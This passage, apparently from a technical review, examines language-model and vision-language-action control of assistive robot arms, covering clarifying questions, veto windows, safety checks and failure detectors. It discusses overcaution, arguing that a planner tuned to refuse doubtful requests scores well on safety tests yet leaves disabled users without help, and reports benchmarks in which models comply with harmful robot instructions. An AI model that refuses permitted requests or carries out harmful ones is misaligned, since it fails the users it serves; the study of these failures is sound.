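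The 11 participants were aged 72 to 91 and had no disability. They tried five set tasks, with up to three attempts at each, and judged whether the robot had succeeded. All 11 eventually got a spoonful from one bowl followed by one from another, and nine got three spoonfuls from the same bowl. Only six got a quick spoonful on the first attempt. During seven minutes of free eating, five people asked Obi to mix foods, although it had no function for this. For two of them, GPT-3.5 had the robot scoop from one bowl after another, which produced a mixed mouthful. Participants could not count on such workarounds, and one noticed that a request for three servings worked differently on different occasions.

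Padmanabha and colleagues drew five design guidelines from the participants' comments. A speech interface should let people customise the robot, accept several steps in one command, work about as fast as a caregiver, respond consistently and be able to converse. Participants gave a median rating of 7 out of 7 for feeling in control, but usability averaged 73 out of 100, with individual scores from 50 to 95. Inconsistency would probably bother a person who depends on the robot at every meal more than someone who tries it for an hour.

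### Edits to tested routines

FEAST, a mealtime robot built around a Kinova arm, leaves fewer decisions to the language model. Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) programmed its feeding, drinking and mouth-wiping skills as behaviour trees, which are branching sets of steps and conditions. The trees in FEAST also have named settings, such as speed. GPT-4o can propose changes to these trees but does not write them.

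If the user complains that the robot is too slow, GPT-4o might propose setting the speed to "high". Software checks that the named steps and settings exist, and returns any error to the model for up to three more tries. A safety check follows. The model may add only three kinds of step: a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retreat of the arm from a position the researchers have tested. Settings must stay within preset ranges, such as low, medium or high for speed. A language model then summarises the outcome for the user.

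A conventional planner, with no language model, puts the skills in order. Each skill has written conditions and effects. For example, picking up the mug requires an empty gripper and a mug within reach, and leaves the mug in the gripper. If the user asks for a drink while the robot is holding the fork, the planner works out that the arm must put away the fork, pick up the mug and bring it to the user's mouth. The planner uses only the defined skills, but it assumes that every step has worked. If the gripper misses the mug, the planner's record still shows the mug in the gripper.

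Before designing their feeding system, FEAST, Jenamani and colleagues asked 21 people who need help with eating what they would want to change about a feeding robot, and sorted the answers into 46 types of request. By their own count, FEAST can handle 36 of these, compared with 17 and 15 for two earlier systems. The comparison favours FEAST because they designed it around these requests.

Two of the 21, both co-authors of the paper, then ate three evaluation meals each at home. One has multiple sclerosis. The other has a spinal cord injury and very little head movement, and controlled a tablet through a reflective dot on the nose. Both cleared their plates or ate until they were full. On average across the meals, the robot picked up food in 89% of attempts and delivered it in 93%. Experimenters stepped in 18 times, including 15 times because of hardware or the web interface and only once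 because of a personalisation request. An occupational therapist who had not worked on FEAST later devised ten scenarios and preferred the personalised robot to the default in all of them.

The checks can miss errors, as they did at one of these meals. The user with multiple sclerosis asked to use a button to end a transfer "when taking a sip", but GPT-4o applied the button to drinks, food and mouth wiping. Every change was permitted, so the checks passed them all. The summary mentioned all three tools, and the user asked the system some questions before sending a more exact request, which worked. But a language model also writes the summaries and answers, and Jenamani and colleagues warn that these can be wrong too. Displaying the changed settings directly from the behaviour tree would avoid that problem.

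### A fixed form

In VoiceGuard, the language model only fills in a form. Xiao and Cossovich run two detectors, which they call the local gate, on a laptop. One listens for "Hey Rudi" and then opens a connection to the language model in the cloud. No audio leaves the laptop before that. The other listens constantly for "stop" and "pause" and signals the arm's controller without going through the language model.

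After the wake phrase, the router, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, receives the raw audio and selects from a fixed list of functions. Its output becomes a packet with six fields. For "bring the cup up so I can drink", the fields include the cup as target, the mouth as destination, the trained module for the task, the checks to run and a transcript for later audits. An ambiguous request such as "bring that" should lead to a clarifying question, and a remark to a caregiver should produce no packet.

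Rule-based software then applies five checks in order:

1. The packet uses a listed function and fills in its fields in the permitted format.
2. It names one object and one destination, with no doubt about either.
3. VoiceGuard has a module for that task and permission to run it.
4. The arm's controller is ready, the object is in view, and no stop or pause is in force.
5. The movements stay within the limits on step size, speed and reach.

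If an argument is missing or ambiguous, the system asks the user about it. For any other failure, the system rejects the packet and the arm does not move. If the packet is accepted, the software picks the SmolVLA module for that object and destination and gives it the exact instruction it was trained on. Users can therefore phrase the request as they like without exposing the policy to unfamiliar wording, which lowered the success of several VLAs on LIBERO-Plus.

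To test the router, the first author spoke 60 utterances: ten phrasings of each of four supported requests, and 20 that were ambiguous or not meant for the robot. The system responded correctly to 55. In a separate test, it completed 16 of 20 deliveries. Most failures were missed grasps, and success varied with lighting and background. If both rates held and were independent, about 73% of supported requests would end in a delivery. With only 20 attempts, the true delivery rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

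No wheelchair user took part, and Xiao and Cossovich's planned study with wheelchair users is still under ethics review. Unlike the person who designed the list of functions, a new user has to find out what it contains, perhaps with slurred speech that the wake-phrase detector misses. The paper also does not break down the five routing errors, which matters because an unnecessary question delays the user by a few seconds, but a packet created from a remark to a caregiver could set the arm moving.

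VoiceGuard's checks have the same gap as FEAST's. They compare the packet with the rules and the scene, so if the router misrecognizes the name of one visible object as another, the packet is still valid and the arm fetches the wrong object.

### A VLA given the user's words directly

The simplest design sends the transcribed command directly to a learned policy that moves the arm, with no separate planner. The voice-only condition of the Assistron study used π0.5 in this way. The user can include details that a form has no field for, such as "the cup behind the pill box, and keep it away from my tube". Whether the policy follows them depends on its training, and some narrowly trained models largely ignore the command.

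A vision-language-action model (VLA) such as SmolVLA outputs movements for any text it receives, including "not now" or "thanks, that was lovely". It has no output for indicating that the text isn't a request, or for asking which cup the user means. The remaining protection comes from the limits on speed, force and reach, which are the same whether the arm is handling a cup of water or a kitchen knife.

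Software could check each subtask that π0.5 generates against a list of permitted ones and hold the arm still if it finds no match. That would catch "pick up the knife" when the user had asked for a spoon, but not a case where the policy generates "pick up the spoon" and then moves the arm toward the knife.

### Speech meant for someone else

People who use assistive arms often have someone else in the room, and much of what they say to a caregiver sounds like a command to the arm, such as "Can you move that cup?" If a microphone picks up 500 sentences a day and the software mistakes 1% of them for commands, the arm will make five unwanted movements a day. A wake phrase lets the software ignore most sentences not meant for the arm, but it adds words to every request, which makes the arm harder to use for somebody who speaks slowly or runs out of breath.

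Ordinary movements can also be mistaken for gesture commands. FEAST can wait for an open mouth before it brings the fork closer, but people also open their mouths to talk. The user with the spinal cord injury therefore created a gesture that required holding the mouth open for longer. The other user kept the default gesture because it required opening the mouth very wide, which rarely happened in conversation. When that user leaned forward to drink from the straw, the software mistook the movement for a nod meaning "finished", and the robot pulled the cup away too soon.

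Camera-based tracking can also mistake someone else for the user. FEAST accepts a head position only within a zone set for the user at the start of the meal. If it detects a head outside that zone, such as a caregiver's behind the chair, the robot goes into a safe state.

Other people may also give the arm commands on purpose. A caregiver sometimes needs to move it out of the way, but a visiting child should probably not be able to send it towards the user's face. None of VoiceGuard's five checks identifies who spoke. Software that recognises speakers by voice could help, but this would be harder if the user's voice changes with fatigue or illness. Commands sent as text from the user's own communication aid or tablet avoid most of the confusion, because bystanders would have to pick up the device to use it.

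### Needs that the request leaves out

A caregiver who hears "bring me my tea" may check that it isn't scalding, put in a straw and sit the person up before offering it. The user doesn't ask for these steps because the caregiver already knows them. A packet with only a target and a destination doesn't include them, and an ordinary camera cannot measure the tea's temperature. Skipping them can be dangerous because some people with a spinal cord injury cannot feel a burn on their legs, and many people who have ALS or have had a stroke have trouble swallowing, so their posture matters when they drink.

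Engineers could store such needs as standing settings that the software adds to every request, such as "always use the straw" or "wait until the seat is upright", so that users would have to state them only once. In the FEAST interviews, one person said they had a tracheostomy, a breathing opening in the neck, and had to eat slowly. A low speed limit stored for that user would keep the arm slow even if a language model later output "high" as the speed.

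Stored settings work less well for needs that vary within a meal. One FEAST user wanted more ranch dressing on the potato wedges and less on the chicken, but the system had a single setting for dipping, so the user had to keep changing it. Temperature also varies within a meal, and a wrong setting for it could scald someone.

### Harmful requests

Language models reject some harmful robot tasks, but tests have found their judgement unreliable. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots from December 2023 to rate robot tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. Of 31 harmful tasks, HuggingChat accepted ten, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. Some wheelchair users compare damage to their chair to having their legs broken, yet all four chatbots accepted taking away a person's mobility aid with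 no indication that the person had agreed.

The chatbots refused harmful tasks more reliably when the prompt named the harm than when it only described the actions. All four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. When the chatbots had to rate a task's acceptability as well as its difficulty, the share of wrong decisions fell from about a fifth to an eighth. Azeem and colleagues ran each prompt only once and tested written judgements, without a robot. They consider a model unsafe if it fails once, by analogy with aircraft testing.

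Newer models still comply with many harmful instructions. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions in a simulated care setting, and the models complied with 54.4% of them on average. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with openly available weights, which matters for anyone who wants to run the planner at home without a network. The models refused plausible-sounding requests, such as tampering with a device or delaying an emergency response, less often than openly destructive ones.

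A newer version of a model is not necessarily safer. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), GPT-5 at its high setting scored 81.4% on safety awareness, but GPT-5.1 scored 54.5%, within the 38–57% range of the open-source models. None of the models' developers had documented training for safe robot planning. Such training may help, since *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports that models trained on examples of reasoning about a robot's physical limits beat all the leading models on its safety tests. Recognising a hazard in a question is different from dealing with it during a task, so *SafetyALFRED* (2026) scores the two separately.

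The mobility-aid example shows that the wording of a request is often not enough to tell whether it is harmful. "Put the walker in the corner" is an ordinary request from the person who uses the walker but may be abuse from someone else, so the software has to know who is asking and whose walker it is. Leaving a language model to decide whom to trust would be a poor solution, since Azeem and colleagues also found a model that labelled "mute" people untrustworthy but not "able-bodied" people. A written rule that gives the user the final say over their own body and equipment would be easier to defend and test.

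### Risks the user is entitled to take

Azeem and colleagues count a wrongly refused task as safe because the robot does nothing. This scoring makes sense for a robot asked to sort criminals from visitors, but a person who cannot pick up a cup may go thirsty if the arm refuses. A planner tuned to refuse anything doubtful would score well on such a test but be very frustrating to use.

Adults are generally free to drink very hot coffee, eat a biscuit against a therapist's advice or have another glass of wine, and needing a robot arm to lift the glass does not take that freedom away. The harder cases are those where the robot adds to the risk. A user may reasonably accept the chance of burning their tongue, but an arm that fails one delivery in five could also spill the coffee on them as it passes over their lap. They can only accept that risk if they know the failure rate. The software could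 require a lidded cup for the delivery instead of refusing to bring the coffee.

When one FEAST user said, "Feed me as fast as you can", the system could speed up without having to assess whether the request was wise, because the researchers had limited its speed to ranges they considered safe.

### Form or free language

For movements near the body, a fixed form is probably the better choice for now. It allows only a few deliveries, so engineers can test each one with the user's own cup and chair. Newer language models should make fewer coding mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, but engineers still could not test every program a model might write.

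The drawback is that the arm can do very little. VoiceGuard needs new demonstrations for every pair that engineers add, and it rejects a request to open the curtains. A single VLA trained on many tasks could handle the whole list without a separate module for each pair, with the form limited to instructions that engineers have tested on that policy. FEAST's coverage of 36 of 46 request types suggests that a bounded system can do much of what people want, at least for meals.

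Free language is easier to justify where a mistake would do little harm, such as choosing the order of bites or telling the robot to be quiet. VoiceGuard records every packet and its outcome. For all other requests, a month of rejections logged in somebody's home would show which skills to train next.

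## Asking the user a question or acting on a guess

If a user says "bring my tea" and there are two mugs on the tray, the software can ask which one they mean, as VoiceGuard does with ambiguous requests, or it can send the arm to the more likely mug. Answering takes the user time and effort. A wrong guess may take more of both, or injure the user.

### When a question is worth its cost

If an answer would settle the matter, the software should ask when

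p · C > c,

where p is the probability that the guess is wrong, C the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of the question. Suppose fetching the wrong mug wastes 120 seconds. A 5-second answer is then worth asking for when the doubt exceeds 5/120, or about 4%. A 30-second answer is worth asking for only above 25%.

Asking is less useful if the software may mishear the answer. If the arm acts on a misheard answer with probability e, the threshold for asking rises to e + c/C. When the recogniser gets one answer in ten wrong, even a 5-second question is worth asking only if the guess has more than about a 14% chance of being wrong. Asking which mug the user wants also doesn't prevent a missed grasp.

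The possibility of injury lowers the level of doubt at which the robot should ask. Suppose one wrong delivery in 1,000 scalds the user, who would give up 100 hours to avoid the burn. This adds 360 seconds to the average time lost to a wrong guess, bringing it to 480 seconds. The 5-second question is then worth asking when the chance of a wrong guess is above 1%, and the 30-second question when it is above 6%. The figure of 100 hours is arbitrary, but leaving injury out amounts to valuing a burn at zero hours.

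A rule that counts only time would expose slow communicators to more wrong guesses. At 20% doubt, the software would ask a user who can answer in 5 seconds, but would guess for one who needs 30 and bring that person the wrong mug one time in five. Anyone who needed more than 120 seconds to answer, as some people who spell with a single switch do, would never be asked. The rule does save these users time, but it ignores injuries such as scalds, which hurt them as much as they hurt fast speakers. It would be fairer to set the same upper limit on doubt for every user whenever a mistake could cause injury, and then look for a quicker way for slow communicators to answer.

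A simulation of robot feeding shows how large this effect can be. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, had a robot choose among six ways to skewer a piece of food or ask the user which to use. Their software asks when

G > w · L.

G is an optimistic estimate for the second-best action minus a pessimistic estimate for the best one, so it grows with doubt about which is better. L is the predicted workload of answering, and w is the weight given to that workload.

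A survey used to predict workload covered 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who imitated such limitations, and 89 people without any. The first two groups together reported an average workload of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the third reported 0.36. With predictions based on the third group, the software asked the user about 87% of foods and earned a task reward of 0.67. With predictions based on the first two, it asked the user about 33% and earned 0.34, only slightly more than the 0.29 earned by a robot that never asked. The figures are rough because the test covered only two foods and three runs. In this test, though, a system designed to spare disabled users effort was much worse at picking up food when its predictions came from the groups meant to represent them.

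### KnowNo and sets of candidate actions

The rule requires a value for p, but language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposes KnowNo to address this. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past examples so that errors stay within a chosen rate, provided new cases resemble the old ones.

For the tea request, KnowNo would work as follows:

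1. A language model receives the request and a text description of the scene, and generates four candidate actions, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probabilities for the five letters serve as scores. Scoring letters avoids a bias in scoring whole sentences, whose probability depends on their length.
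3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the software turns them into a question for the user.

The threshold comes from scenarios for which a person has marked the right answer. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. For each scenario, the software calculates one minus the score that the model gave to the right answer. To allow an error rate ε with N scenarios, it sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

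⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉.

With 400 scenarios and an error rate of 15%, this is the 341st value. If that value is 0.8, the software keeps all options that score at least 0.2. Suppose the model gives the white mug 0.55, the blue mug 0.30, and the other three options 0.15 between them. Both mugs pass, so the software asks the user which one to fetch. If the white mug had scored 0.90, the arm would have fetched it without asking.

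The right answer in a new, similar scenario is equally likely to fall at any position among the sorted values, so it has at least an 85% chance of passing the threshold. Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly more cautiously to allow for an unlucky draw of scenarios. For tasks with several steps, they use the lowest score that a right answer received at any step, so that the error rate applies to the whole task.

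### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the robot will complete at least a chosen share of tasks, such as 85%, averaged over scenarios like those used to set the threshold. The guarantee also assumes that the text describes the scene correctly, the user answers truthfully and the arm succeeds at whatever it attempts. The last assumption did not always hold when Ren and colleagues tested a mobile robot in an office kitchen. KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, above its 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

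The assumption that scenarios are similar may not hold in a new home. If engineers set the threshold with able-bodied speakers in a laboratory kitchen, the 85% success rate does not carry over to a user with dysarthria whose shelf holds six similar containers. An 85% average can also include a much lower success rate on requests where mistakes are dangerous. A robot that succeeds with 90% of food requests and 40% of medicine requests still reaches 85% overall if one request in ten is for medicine. When KnowNo keeps only one option and that option is wrong, the robot acts on it without asking or warning the user.

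The guarantee holds however poor the language model is, but the robot asks more questions when the model is poor. With the same 85% target in the kitchen scenarios, the robot asked questions in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5. In another test, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to the preferences of a simulated person. With a target of 75%, it succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked. However, it needed help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials. If each trial had three steps, a user who takes 30 seconds to answer a question would spend about 52 seconds per trial answering an average of 1.7 questions.

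### Successors to KnowNo

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions and account for what the arm can do. *LBAP* (2024) combined the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether an action is feasible. *CoFineLLM* (2025) argues that applying conformal prediction only after training can lead to a prohibitive number of requests for help. It uses conformal prediction while training the planner, to produce smaller prediction sets, and reports significantly fewer requests for help than its baselines. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) estimates the ambiguity of a request separately from the chance of carrying it out. The distinction matters because the user can resolve an ambiguity but may be unable to help with a difficult grasp. Researchers can compare such methods on *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen requests.

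*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the movements a learned policy proposes. The policy generates ten possible movement sequences, and a second network predicts the camera images each would produce. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words and scores them against the request, along with "none of the above". Conformal prediction uses these scores to determine which options to keep. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to steer the arm, and the policy learns from the correction.

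Before scoring the proposed movements, the model also lists what the user might have meant. In one example, the user asks for a block to go into the hole on their dominant-hand side, and all ten proposed movements use the right-hand hole. A model that only compared these movements would confidently choose that hole. If the model also lists the possibility that the user is left-handed, "none of the above" becomes more likely.

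With a real arm, asking clarifying questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over always acting, though each condition had only 20 trials. When the task was putting a cup in a bin, people had to intervene in 6% of time steps, compared with 10% for HG-DAgger, where they watched and took over when they saw fit. But Yuan and colleagues count each question as one time step because they consider answering easier than steering. A user who spells with a switch might take longer to give one answer than the whole task takes.

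The scoring in *PACT* (2026) has a similar problem. Its "Clarification Utility" divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 95% of the time and asks a question at every second step scores 0.63, while one that never asks and is right 70% of the time scores 0.70. The measure doesn't account for how long answers take or how serious the mistakes are, so a developer who optimised for it could make an assistive arm more dangerous.

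### Making questions and mistakes cheaper

Software can often replace an open question with a yes-or-no question, which a user can answer with a blink. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user wants the white mug, a 20% chance that they want the blue mug and a 10% chance that they want a glass. If the software asks about the most likely object first, it needs 1.3 questions on average to identify the right one, because two noes leave only the glass. At three seconds per question, this takes about four seconds, which could bring the time a slow communicator needs close to a fast speaker's.

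A robot can use past choices as defaults. If the user has wanted the white mug on 18 of the last 20 mornings, guessing white has about a 10% chance of being wrong and wastes 12 seconds on average, so asking is worthwhile if it takes 5 seconds but not if it takes 30. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a robot that observes which tasks users do themselves and infers what help they need. In one scenario, the user did the tasks within easy reach and wanted help with the high ones. In another, some of the robot's suggestions were infeasible, possibly because the model could not judge an object's weight by sight. Because the method relies on watching users do tasks, it would learn little about a person who cannot use their arms.

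The arm can also begin with a movement that is easy to reverse, such as hovering over the white mug. If the user can redirect it before the grasp, a wrong guess may waste 15 seconds instead of 120. In that case, even a 5-second question saves time on average only when the guess has more than a 33% chance of being wrong.

Alternatively, the software can announce "white mug" and give the user a few seconds to veto it. With a window of w seconds and a probability m that the user fails to object in time, announcing beats acting at once if

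p · (1 − m) · C > w,

leaving aside the time it takes to say what they want instead. With a 5-second window and one veto in ten missed, this requires about 4.6% doubt. The arm can save time by starting a harmless part of the movement during the window.

With a veto window, the arm acts on its guess unless the user objects in time. It goes ahead even if the user can't object because they are coughing or the eye tracker has lost them. If the arm asks a question instead, it stays still until the user answers. Veto windows are therefore much better suited to fetching an empty mug than to bringing hot tea to someone's lips.

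### A veto that cannot stop the arm

The brain-robot interface by Zhang and colleagues has such a window, but with a serious flaw. Zhang and colleagues designed it for severely paralysed people who cannot speak. The user wears an augmented-reality headset, which overlays text and symbols on their view of the room, and a cap that records electrical activity from the scalp.

The user looks at an object for three seconds, and the headset displays its name and two options, "Place" and "Use". The user imagines pushing something away with the left arm to choose "Place", or pulling something closer with the right arm to choose "Use". The software accepts a choice once it classifies the signals the same way three times in a row. It then displays the command for five seconds before π0.5 moves the robot arm.

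If the user looks away before the software accepts a choice, the software cancels the selection. If the user looks away during the five-second display, it sends the opposite command. Zhang and colleagues included this reversal because brain signals are hard to classify. The classifier averaged 70% accuracy in offline tests. If one of two options is wrong, the other is probably what the user wanted.

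But the user may want neither. Suppose the display shows "Place" for a mug, and the user starts coughing and turns away. Looking at the command confirms it and looking away reverses it, so the software treats this as a correction, and the arm brings the mug towards their face. Software limits keep the arm from getting too close, but the user can no longer choose to have it do nothing.

Treating every look away as a cancellation would fix this with a modest delay. If 30% of choices were wrong and each repeat took 15 seconds, the average command would take about six seconds longer.

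Eighteen healthy people (mean age 32) tested the interface. After 48 calibration trials and up to five minutes of practice, they had the arm bring a mug and put it in a rack, put a spoon in a drawer, and put a plate in an oven. Seven of the eight subtasks each succeeded in all 18 attempts. The eighth, placing the mug, succeeded in 18 of 20 because two participants had to resend the command. Online accuracy in identifying the intended action averaged 86%, helped by the reversal feature and the three-in-a-row rule.

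The tasks took between 112 and 132 seconds on average. In the drinking task, the arm moved for about 39 of the 112 seconds, and the rest was spent selecting, waiting and drinking. Participants rated usability at 77 out of 100 and gave their lowest rating to using the system independently. The software could not detect a failed attempt; it reset after 40 seconds. Everyone followed a set sequence of commands, so the high success rates are not evidence of what happens when a user changes their mind.

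Selecting an object by gaze also involves a guess, because people look at things they don't want. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study with 24 non-disabled people in which 70% of selections succeeded when looking at an object for half a second selected it. Small and overlapping objects caused many of the errors. Even if only a third of the failures were selections of the wrong object, a 5-second confirmation would be justified.

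### Implicit control

With implicit control, the robot adjusts to the user's natural behaviour without asking a question or needing a command. *Control Without Control* analyses comments from people who tried two such feeding systems. WAFFLE uses glasses with a motion sensor and a contact microphone to detect chewing, talking and head movement, and the robot waits until the user seems ready for another bite. CRAFTT uses video of the face and head to estimate comfort, and adjusts the robot's speed and how close it brings the food.

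All 11 comments about workload described less effort. Of the 30 comments about responsiveness, 24 described a feeling of control. One participant with a motor impairment said of WAFFLE, "I'm in control of the meal". But only two of the 43 participants across both studies had motor impairments, and people who helped build the systems took part in the analysis.

When the software misread a signal, users had to watch the robot more closely. One participant reported that WAFFLE sometimes failed to notice they were still chewing. Facial cues may be even less reliable for people with facial weakness or involuntary movements. Implicit signals also suit some decisions better than others. For example, chewing can show when to bring the next bite but not which mug the user wants.

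### What disabled users prefer

Too many questions can exhaust people. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave, including how fast it should move and how often it should notify them. The participants watched videos of the robot and gave their preferences in three ways. When choosing between pairs of settings, they completed only about 41 of 153 comparisons within the 30-minute limit, or one every 44 seconds. One participant was so tired afterwards that it affected their ratings of the next method.

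Commenting freely took about six minutes and filling out a questionnaire took about four, and both were much less tiring. A short conversation during setup could therefore provide defaults that make many later questions unnecessary. The study did not test how people feel about interruptions during a task, and all participants could speak or type.

Some users may barely mind occasional questions. Banerjee and colleagues tested their feeding robot with 19 people. Selective asking gave 26% higher task success than never asking, and increased workload 47% less than always asking. The one participant with a severe mobility limitation, a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis, reported low effort with every method, including constant questions. The researchers suggest that this person was used to asking for help every day. Software that models workload from group averages could wrongly stop asking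 such a user questions.

None of these studies measured whether users resent being second-guessed. The risk is probably greatest for people with dysarthria, because an uncertain transcript leaves more candidate actions above the threshold, and they would have to confirm requests that clear speakers make only once. Unlike "Are you sure you want coffee?", which challenges a choice the user has already made, "The white mug or the blue one?" leaves the choice with them. Professionals may also want the system to make decisions that users would find presumptuous. The therapists who reviewed Shankar and colleagues' system marked it down partly because it didn't adjust settings from a diagnosis alone, before the user had commented. Users could instead set how much doubt triggers a question about ordinary fetching, with a fixed limit for actions that could injure them.

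## Detecting that a policy is failing

The arm can miss a mug or let it slip even when the system has correctly identified which one the user wants, and the user may not notice in time. A failure detector monitors the policy as it runs and raises an alarm when the current attempt looks likely to fail.

Each time the policy outputs a new action chunk, the detector receives some of what the policy used or produced, such as camera images, the instruction, the planned movements or the network's internal values. It returns a score, and software raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Other software then has to stop the arm and deal with whatever it is holding. A timer, like the 40-second reset in the brain-robot interface by Zhang and colleagues, is a much cruder substitute. It eventually catches a frozen arm, but if a cup tips over after five seconds, the contents will spill long before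 the timer runs out.

### Signs that an attempt is going wrong

One family of detectors measures how unfamiliar a situation is by calculating how far the policy's current inputs or internal features are from those recorded in demonstrations or successful attempts. These detectors need no recordings of failures. But they can raise many false alarms in a new home, because a new mug or tablecloth is unfamiliar even if a broadly trained policy may handle it well.

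Another family compares successive action chunks. If a policy plans 50 movements and the arm carries out 15 before the next picture, the new chunk covers much of the same stretch of time as the unused part of the old one. A policy that plans to pass the pill box on the left, then on the right, then on the left again has probably lost its way. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, divide the disagreement by the speed of the planned motion, because a centimetre matters more in a slow, precise movement. They also smooth it over time, since a single change of plan is often harmless:

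sₜ = 0.9 · sₜ₋₁ + 0.1 · dₜ,

where dₜ is the latest disagreement and sₜ the score. The smoothing causes a delay. If the disagreement jumps from zero to a constant level, the score needs seven new chunks to get halfway there, which is 3.5 seconds for a policy that re-plans twice a second. The method also needs overlapping chunks. It would not have worked in SmolVLA's real-robot tests, where the arm carried out each chunk in full.

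A probe is a small network that takes the policy's internal features as input. Engineers can train it on past attempts to output a failure score. This is fast, but most probes need recorded failures for training.

Finally, a separate vision-language model can look at the camera images and judge whether the task is progressing. It may recognise a cup lying on its side as a bad sign without any training on spilled cups. However, *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) points out that these models generally recognise a failure only once it is visible, and that running a large model at every step takes a lot of computation.

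### SAFE

*SAFE* (2025), by Gu, Ju and colleagues, describes a probe for policies that perform many tasks. Earlier detectors usually covered a single task, which is impractical for an arm that receives new requests every day. Gu and colleagues ran simulated tasks with π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs actions as discrete codes, and plotted its internal features. Failed attempts at different tasks fell in the same region of the plot. In one attempt, the features moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot. This suggested that a detector could learn general signs of failure and recognize them in new tasks.

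To train the detector, the researchers run the policy many times and label each attempt as a success or a failure. They do not need to mark when the failure began. At every step, a two-layer network g turns the features e from the policy's last layer into a number between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)),

where σ squeezes each output into that range. Training pushes the totals up for failed attempts and down for successful ones. A second version uses an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. Both add less than a millisecond per step.

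Because the score accumulates, the threshold has to rise during the attempt. Suppose successful attempts add 0.1 per step on average, and the threshold at each step is 1.5 above their average total so far. The arm lifts the cup normally for ten steps, which brings the score to 1.0. Then the cup starts to slip, and each step adds 0.8. The score is 1.8 at step 11 and 2.6 at step 12, below the thresholds of 2.6 and 2.7. At step 13 it reaches 3.4, above the threshold of 2.8, and the alarm sounds. A fixed threshold of 2.8 would also flag a successful attempt that lasted 30 steps, since its total would be about 3.0.

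Gu and colleagues tested the detector on three simulated tabletop policies and on a reproduction of π0 in a second simulator. On a real arm, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a marker in a cup, and kept three tasks out of training. They report the chance that a failed attempt gets a higher peak score than a successful one. Guessing would give 50%.

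In simulation, the simpler version scored 81.4% on tasks from its training data and 78.0% on new ones. On the real arm, it scored 86.8% on training tasks and 64.2% on new ones. This means that when a real arm attempts an unfamiliar task, the detector ranks a failure above a success less than two-thirds of the time. That was still better than every alternative tested. Two learned detectors of unfamiliar features scored 46% and 52% on the same tasks. When plotted, features from the real arm also did not separate as cleanly as those from simulation, which Gu and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of tasks.

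In one simulated setting, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, before the arm had done much that could go wrong. An alarm that early would be especially valuable to a user who cannot intervene, since a cup, for example, would still be on the tray. The early alarms may partly reflect difficult starting positions in that simulator, though, and starting positions in a kitchen could be different.

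### What the conformal band promises

SAFE uses conformal prediction to set its rising threshold. Engineers calculate the average and spread of the scores at each step across a separate set of successful attempts. They place the threshold far enough above the average that only a chosen share of successful attempts, α, should ever cross it. The region below the threshold is called a conformal band.

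The band has to limit false alarms over the whole attempt. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of healthy steps and these errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 55% of successful attempts with 80 steps. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

A new successful attempt is guaranteed to stay below the threshold at every step with probability at least 1 − α, provided it comes from the same conditions as the attempts used to build the band. With α at 10%, at most one successful attempt in ten triggers an alarm on average. This guarantee limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it while missing every failure. The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how often the arm fails and how many failures the detector catches, so it is not necessarily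 90%.

A new home breaks this condition because the distribution shift changes the policy's features, and even successful attempts may get higher failure scores than those in the laboratory. On unfamiliar tasks, SAFE exceeded its false-alarm limit in three of five test settings, including the real arm. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such limits on unseen simulated tasks. A band set for 10% false alarms flagged 14.9% of successes on average, and one set for 40% flagged 74%.

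Users can also disrupt the timing. The band relies on step 20 of one attempt being comparable with step 20 of another. If the user coughs and the arm waits, the same motion comes at a later step and the total keeps growing. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold partly because their attempts varied so much in length.

Engineers could rebuild the band from successful attempts in the user's home. In the simplest conformal methods, this takes at least nine successes for a 10% false-alarm limit and 99 for a 1% limit. An arm that succeeds 16 times a day would reach 99 in just over six days, though somebody would have to confirm each success. This would be easier if the user asked for the same cup every morning, because new attempts would closely resemble old ones. Buying different cups or moving the arm to the other armrest would mean starting again.

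### Alarms in a day of 20 requests

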